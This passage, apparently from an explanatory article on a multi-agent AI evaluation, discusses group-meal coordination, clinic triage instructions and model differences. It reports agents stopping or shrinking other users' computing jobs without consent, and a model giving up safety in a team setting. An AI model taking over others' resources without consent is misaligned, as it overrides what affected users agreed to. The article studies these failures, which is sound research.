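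In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's working context by the time of the order in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without the rule. This failure between agents was fairly mundane, and the remedy was a change to the ordering software.

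### How much is the model's own training to blame?

A sceptic of the multi-agent approach can argue that many of these failures start inside a single model. If training rewards the wrong thing, as in the hotel commission example, analysing the game will show who loses but won't change the reward. A model that makes up facts will also do so when no other agent is involved.

The clinic results support this argument. Many agents had been offering urgent patients a waiting list or a later date. The researchers told them not to, and to act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the Opus 5 teams went from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator was run without the instructions, so it might have improved with them too. Still, better instructions to each agent more than closed the original gap without changing the patients'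 competing interests.

Differences between models also support this. In the computing scenarios, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. The agents faced the same scarcity, so the difference presumably comes from how developers trained the models. These figures warrant some caution because a Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

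But runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. Leaving everyone else's work alone is considerate, but the budget may end up badly spent. Whether a takeover counts as a failure depends on what the users would have agreed to, a question that wouldn't come up in a test of one agent with one user.

As the sceptic says, game theory doesn't repair a badly trained model, but Wang proposed it only for examining conflicts of interest. The sepsis results are harder for the sceptic to explain, because the same model gave up much more safety in a team than alone. Training may be part of the remedy even there. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, because agents that meet in a shared workspace may not have a team lead.
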